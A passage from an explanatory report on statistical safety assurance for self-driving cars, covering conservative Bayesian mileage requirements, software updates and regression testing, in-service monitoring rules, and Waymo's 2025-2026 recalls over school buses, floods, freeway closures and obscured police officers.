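Kalra and Paddock's method gives 275 million miles. A developer with strong prior evidence needs only a quarter of that distance, but one with weak evidence needs more than the full 275 million. The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior, since an assessor who starts with 95% confidence has already accepted the claim.

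The 90% therefore needs a good justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems and, above all, a separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods if it does not rely on machine learning. This gives reasonable confidence in a simple brake controller but less in the detection of a child, because the subsystem will not stop the car for a child that has not been detected. No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

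With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, and after a death the least favourable prior moves the 90% down to that minimum. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the assumed minimum, which is hard to estimate.

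The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior can be conservative for confidence in a limit but too optimistic for another quantity, such as the expected death rate.

Like Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the formula assumes that next year's roads are as dangerous to the car as last year's, which is part of what anyone making the persistence claim has to show.

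### Carrying a record over to new software or new roads

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a change from A to B. These can be two versions of the software in one place, or two cities with the same software. The assessor now also states a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. If A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the other numbers stay the same, B needs the following distance without a death before the developer can claim the human death rate for it:

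| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The 90% row comes from applying their formula. A doubt of one in a hundred adds 19 million miles to the driving required, because it allows the possibility that A is excellent and B is just over the limit, and A's record provides no evidence against that.

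At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than the 69 million that A needed with no earlier record. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal but has no such direct confidence in B. If the evidence about simulation and safety subsystems also applies to B, the assessor should say so.

A longer record for A reduces the miles B needs only up to a point. At 99% confidence that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own once A has driven about 93 million. At 80% confidence, B always needs at least about 160 million miles, however far A has driven. If A's record becomes extremely long, B's requirement starts to rise again, because the record makes it increasingly likely that A is better than B.

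Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a change of season. They criticise the common practice of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it. In their example, the developer of a car that has driven in a city in winter wants to claim that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on this basis they assign 90% confidence to summer being no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

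The first of these percentages looks too high. With no winter record, a prior that satisfies the paper's stated assumptions can give only 82.7%, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. The numbers are therefore more useful as an illustration than as a guide to how much driving to reuse.

The direction of the change matters more. An assessor has some reason to expect easier driving when conditions move from winter to summer, but drift is often a reason to expect harder driving, as when scooters multiply or a camera ages. Comparing the share of adverse scenarios also requires a list of them, which won't include new hazards. A developer can therefore defend the claim "no worse than last year" most easily for the changes that are least worrying.

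### Why frequent updates weaken the old record

Developers can update the software as roads change, but each update creates a new system, and the earlier miles were driven by the previous version. If the fleet of 1,000 cars receives an update every six weeks, each version drives 8.4 million miles before it is replaced. That is less than half of the 19 million miles needed even when the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the last.

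Doubt also accumulates with each update. If each of ten updates independently has a 99% chance of being no worse than the version before, the chance that all ten are no worse is about 90%. On this evidence, the developer can be only about 90% sure that the latest version is no worse than the one that produced the driving record.

Past driving data become less relevant when the software or the roads change. Even if the software stayed the same, the fleet would need 345 days to drive 69 million miles, and by then some of the streets it drove early on would have changed.

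Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on a trend of improvement from one update to the next, at least when the trend is a fall in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. One bad update can end any trend, and disengagements are an indirect measure of danger.

Keeping part of the system stable is more promising. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most serious crashes and stays the same through many updates, its record continues to grow. Zhao and colleagues give this as a possible reason to treat the car's overall failure rate as constant, but they also note that a retrained network makes different mistakes, so the subsystem faces failures that its record may not include.

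The developer can also limit what an update changes. Engineers can compare the plans of the old and new versions on stored recordings, much as in shadow mode. If the plans differ in only 0.1% of the driving, engineers can focus their tests on those moments. This gives them more reason to believe that the new version is no worse, at least in situations like the recorded ones. The developer can release small corrections of this kind quickly and fully retrain the system only a few times a year, with longer tests. Of these options, limiting the scope of an update seems the most practical, because it lets the assessor justify φ instead of guessing it.

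### Regression testing

In a regression test, engineers run a new version on every scenario that the old version has faced. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80, having fixed 50 failures and introduced 30. This is a real improvement in the number of failures, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But if the 50 were scrapes in car parks and the 30 involve children, the risk has gone up. The developer should therefore look beyond the total score, examine each new failure, and weight it by exposure and severity.

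The number of scenarios needed is calculated the same way as for miss rates. In the scooter example, a rise of one in 100,000 mattered. To rule out a rise that large with 95% confidence, the new version has to pass about 300,000 independent scenarios that the old one passed.

The test collection also goes out of date, and some of its expected answers become wrong when the rules change. For example, a planner that correctly drives at 20 mph on a Welsh street would fail a scenario recorded under the old 30 mph limit. The developer should update the expected answers, add recent scenarios and, as with any test set, keep some scenarios unseen until the final check.

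### Staged release

After these tests, a developer can run the new version in shadow mode, then put it in a few cars, then in more. If the other cars keep the old version during this rollout, both versions operate in the same weather and roadworks, so a difference in their performance is probably due to the software.

The rarer a fault is, the longer a stage must run to reveal it. Suppose minor collisions normally happen once in 10,000 miles and the new version doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer needs about 80,000 miles of driving, which 100 cars cover in four days. If the new version doubles the rate of crashes that normally happen once in a million miles, the same 100 cars need more than a year to detect it.

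For rare crashes, the developer can use a form of conservative inference to decide how large the next stage may be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "bootstrapping" confidence, in a 2022 paper that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites. A simple version assumes a confidence θ that the new version will cause no serious crash in the whole period, and nothing about how bad it is otherwise. Let z be the probability that a bad version would have survived the miles driven so far, and let the next stage be r times as long as those miles. The chance that the next stage passes without a serious crash is then

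(θ + (1 − θ)z^(1+r)) ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)z).

Nobody knows z, so the developer uses the value that makes the result smallest. With θ = 90%, this gives:

| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance that it passes without a serious crash |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles so far | 99.6% |
| Equal to the miles so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times the miles so far | 92.7% |

Before the first mile, the figure is 90%. Small steps are therefore much safer than large ones, even though the developer has learned nothing about why the car is safe. This result holds only if the next stage uses the same software under the same conditions. After a move to a new district or another software update, the developer has to begin again with short stages.

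### What standards require once the cars are in service

Under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on functional insufficiencies, developers should plan field monitoring before release. They should look for unforeseen hazards and for assumptions that no longer hold, assess the risk and respond. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the safety of the whole automated driving system, including after deployment. Neither is a law, although a regulator or court may treat them as good practice.

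UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, links monitoring most closely to the safety case. Its safety performance indicators are quantities measured in service that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the claim is that the detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, the indicator could be the miss rate for wheelchair users in labelled recordings. If that rate reaches 1%, the claim is false and the developer has to act, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard does not set the 1% limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list UL 4600 among the standards that explicitly encourage the use of evidence from operation.

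### What the law requires once the cars are in service

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is in force, most recently in the version of March 2026. It has a limited reach for now. Since 2022, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles under a scheme for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The 2026 amendment prepares the end of this limit for automated valet parking first, and it leaves the rules on reporting in service unchanged. These rules set three deadlines for manufacturers:

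| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Without delay | Collisions with the ADS engaged that cause an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold |
| Within one month | Listed occurrences that the manufacturer needs to remedy, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop |
| Every year | All listed types of occurrence, as totals per hour or kilometre |

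In the yearly report, the manufacturer must show that it has detected no inconsistency with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on the market, and explain how it has dealt with significant new problems. This comes close to the persistence claim. But a manufacturer with a poor monitor will also detect no inconsistency, and totals per kilometre can hide a decline for one class of road user. The rules set deadlines for reporting a problem but not for detecting it, so they leave the manufacturer to propose the time in the third premise and the authority to question it.

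The regulation also gives the approved software an identification number. If a company records that number with every mile and every crash, it can separate the records of different software versions. Any argument about whether evidence from one version applies to another requires this separation.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The forum approved two regulations with the same technical requirements because countries belong to different treaties.

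UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, is not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, dates from 24 June 2026 and binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law. Its supporters included China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that collects documents on vehicle rules.

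Japan's representative explained that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

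This approach suits changing roads because a fixed list of tests would go out of date. It also gives authorities the harder task of judging whether a company's thresholds and delays are good enough. The guidance meant to help them was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). One proposal would add references on safety performance indicators, and the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations themselves.

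## What happened when working robotaxis met rare situations?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its record in 2025 and 2026 is the best practical test of these arguments, because its rivals have much less of a record. For instance, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

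Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a report on the defect, its history and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software remotely, so a recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. The reports give precise dates, but Waymo writes them, so they reflect the company's view of what went wrong.

### School buses

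When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and wait while these signals are on.

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then setting off again too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to clear the way.

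The same features had been present earlier without causing this behaviour. The roads had not changed, and the cars had evidently recognised the buses, since they slowed or stopped for them. A change to one part of the software had made a sensible rule in another part dangerous. Regression tests are meant to catch such side effects, but Waymo does not explain in the recall report why its tests missed this one.

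The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. An internal committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix outside the usual schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November. That was 56 days after the first known case, close to the 60 days in the scooter example. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, or roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions.

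School districts counted 19 school bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* notes that at least five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that it had a fix. Some of those five may involve cars still waiting for the update.

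*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. The district's request covered only a few streets for a few hours a day.

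Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin while school buses were picking up students on 12 January 2026, when one failed in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. As of March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

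In this case the car responded correctly at first, and the remote assistant then gave it a wrong answer. A safety case that relies on remote assistants therefore needs measured error rates for both the assistants and the network. It also needs a rule for what the car should do when an assistant's answer conflicts with its sensors.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. According to Reuters, NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it counted had occurred after Waymo completed the software fix. The total count is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

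That finding shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the fix, and almost 51 between the fix and the query. If nothing had improved, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even without any growth in the fleet. If 40 incidents had come before the fix and 60 after, for example, most would have come after it even though the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters.

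Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and pursues it. The rate of violations per stopped school bus would be much better evidence, and Waymo could estimate it from its own recordings.

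### Floodwater on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the car drove into the flooded lane in San Antonio. On 4 April, another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today.

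On 20 April, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict its cars at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 cars. The restrictions reduce how often a car meets a flood, but not the chance that it drives into one it meets. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Until that is ready, the cars depend on the restrictions to keep them away from deep water, and these would not help much if a water main burst on a dry day.

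A flooded lane was a foreseeable danger, and in February Waymo had used a flooded cul-de-sac to advertise its world model. It is not publicly known whether the driving software had learned from such scenes, but in this case the car detected the water and still failed to stop. Waymo says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, where stopping in a lane is itself dangerous, so the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping. This is a guess, because Waymo does not explain why the car didn't stop.

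### Closed freeway lanes

In 2025, Waymo extended its service to freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It has since had to withdraw its cars from freeways more than once.

The first known incursions were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told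 CBS that his car sped up among the construction signs, with police in the distance.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It began updating them on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

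The problem had returned by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that the cars failed to identify lanes closed off with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November to keep them away from such lanes, so the last three incidents show that this restriction failed, as the earlier remedy had.

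On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the order. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until the company showed that its corrections worked. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Its recall of 19 November covers 4,488 cars and still has no final remedy.

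Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn incidents, but these are too few to show how dangerous such incidents are. By the same calculation as for death-free miles, they are compatible with a crash probability of up to 24% each. Even this limit assumes that the incidents were independent, and they probably were not. The 13 incursions in spring happened on three days, and because Waymo's cars share their software, a closure that confuses one car can also confuse the cars that follow.

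### People hidden from view

The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo at a junction correctly stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause.

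A developer counting examples could easily miss this gap. A dataset may contain thousands of correctly labelled officers and still have hardly any scenes in which an officer signals, disappears behind a lorry and expects drivers to keep waiting. Whether the car should set off depends on what happened several seconds earlier, but "junction clear" might be a reasonable label for a single image from the moment it did. The developer therefore has to list and test whole sequences.

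In January 2026, a more familiar danger led to another investigation when a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* says that the girl had climbed out of a stopped car and that the Waymo was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

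With the half-second reaction and firm braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 m from 10 mph. So the robotaxi may have detected the girl as soon as she was visible and still have been going too fast. Accident data alone are not enough to determine the right speed, because it also depends on how much delay people will accept outside every school.

### A power cut across San Francisco

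On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark signals. HeadTopics reports that the cars blocked streets, held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and forced Waymo to shut down its service. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Stopping at a broken signal is cautious and causes other people little trouble when one car does it, but dozens of cars stopping at once are a hazard. A test that puts one robotaxi in front of one dark signal would not show this, because the harm depends on how many other cars have also stopped. There can also be too few remote assistants when half a city loses power.

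### What kind of failure was each case?

| Case | Kind of failure | After the first countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong decision after recognition, caused by an update | Further violations |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote assistant | Waymo reports no citations since March |
| Floodwater, April 2026 | Wrong decision after recognition | Final remedy still in development in May |
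| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Missing recognition of signs | Incursions in the Bay Area in May |
| Bay Area freeway lanes, May 2026 | Missing recognition, wrong priority or both | Incursions again in autumn |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | Wrong decision after recognition | No other known collision |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Changed conditions across a whole city | Not tested by a similar outage on record |

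In at least three of the seven cases, the car recognised what mattered but then did the wrong thing. The research planners that drove into vehicles they had already detected failed in much the same way. Checking that the training data contained enough school buses, floods and police officers would probably not have revealed these defects. Waymo's earlier recalls also had mixed causes. Geo News lists one over how the cars predicted the movement of a towed vehicle and another over how they responded to poles and similar fixed objects.

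These situations were also all known. Any American engineer would list school buses and roadworks as hazards, and the criteria for Waymo's own WOD-E2E dataset include a uniformed person directing traffic. An estimate of the missing mass would therefore have given no warning of them.

Changes in service also contributed, although it is hard to say how much. On freeways, cars encountered lane closures at high speed, which they seldom do on city streets. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* mentions another expansion, a larger ODD that the California DMV approved in November 2025. Such expansions change the mix of situations, as drift does, but the company chooses when to make them. It can collect data and run tests for the new roads first, so it has less excuse for being surprised by them.

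### What the public record leaves out about training data

The published documents neither support nor rule out a shortage of roadworks in the training data as the cause of the freeway incursions. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in its reports on school buses, floods and freeway works. Waymo gave part of the explanation elsewhere on the form, but did not mention training data.

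Several explanations fit the May incursions equally well. The recordings may have contained too few examples of driving at freeway speed towards lanes closed by cones. They may have contained plenty that were poorly labelled. Or the network may have recognised the cones while another part of the software, learned or written by hand, ranked another hazard above them. More recordings would help in the first case but might not in the third.

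Better recognition of construction zones could come from retraining on recordings that Waymo found in its fleet data, from staged closures, or from a new rule, and the description of the remedy does not settle which. To find out, a reviewer would need the number of separate lane closures in the training and test data, the miss rate on lane closures before and after the June update, and an account of which component changed. Waymo has published none of this in its recall reports.

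In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning is making the fixes harder. The recall reports do not contain the answer. His other criticism, that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes, has firmer support. He was writing about the June recall, and the autumn incidents have strengthened this criticism.

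### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers have. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and the company claimed nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. BGR reports that in December 2025 Waymo claimed 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave Axios the pedestrian figure as 12 times fewer injury crashes. Rivers gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

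These are Waymo's own figures. The company says it compares its cars with "statistically comparable human benchmarks", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The choice of benchmark affects the result. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so the human miles need to come from roads similar to those Waymo's cars use. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes, which makes them look safer than they are unless the analyst corrects for it. An average over all human drivers includes drunk ones, and sober drivers in new cars would be a harder standard to beat.

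Even so, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is probably real. If its benchmark were twice the true human rate, an 80% reduction would shrink only to 60%. An independent Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but it compared Waymo with its own past rather than with human drivers.

There is much less evidence about deaths. As of February, Waymo's total mileage was below the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, and Waymo's miles came from many software versions and an expanding set of roads.

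### How both can be true

A low average crash rate does not contradict repeated failures in particular situations, because the average gives each situation a weight equal to its share of the driving. The following rates are invented:

| | Share of miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Robotaxi injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95% | 5 | 1 |
| Freeways | 5% | 1 | 2 |
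| All roads | 100% | 4.8 | 1.05 |

The robotaxi's overall rate is 78% lower than a human driver's, but on freeways it is twice as dangerous. A passenger choosing a freeway route would want to know the freeway figure.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo's recall reports and accounts of them list 24 incursions into closed freeway areas between April and November 2026. At two million miles a week, a fleet drives about 60 million miles in that time. Suppose that human drivers would have 12 serious crashes over this distance, and that robotaxis would have 91% fewer, or about 1.1, in the rest of their driving. If each incursion had a 5% chance of ending in a serious crash, the 24 would add an expected 1.2. The incursions would then account for more than half of the robotaxis' expected serious crashes, while the total stayed 81% below the human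 figure. There would also be a 29% chance that none of the 24 ended in a serious crash, in which case the danger would not appear in the serious-crash statistics at all.

The 5% is made up, and the true figure could be much lower. Nobody outside Waymo can estimate it well, partly because the public record includes the number of failures but not the number of times the cars handled the same situation correctly. Twelve citations for passing school buses would mean one failure in 100 if the cars had met 1,200 stopped buses, and one in 10,000 if they had met 120,000.

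A comparison with human drivers in the same situation would help too, and it might favour Waymo. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. But unlike one human driver's mistake, a software defect can recur in thousands of cars until the company corrects it, so regulators have reason to act on a specific defect even when the cars' average safety record is good. California's DMV did so in November, when it closed the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars and let them continue on city streets.
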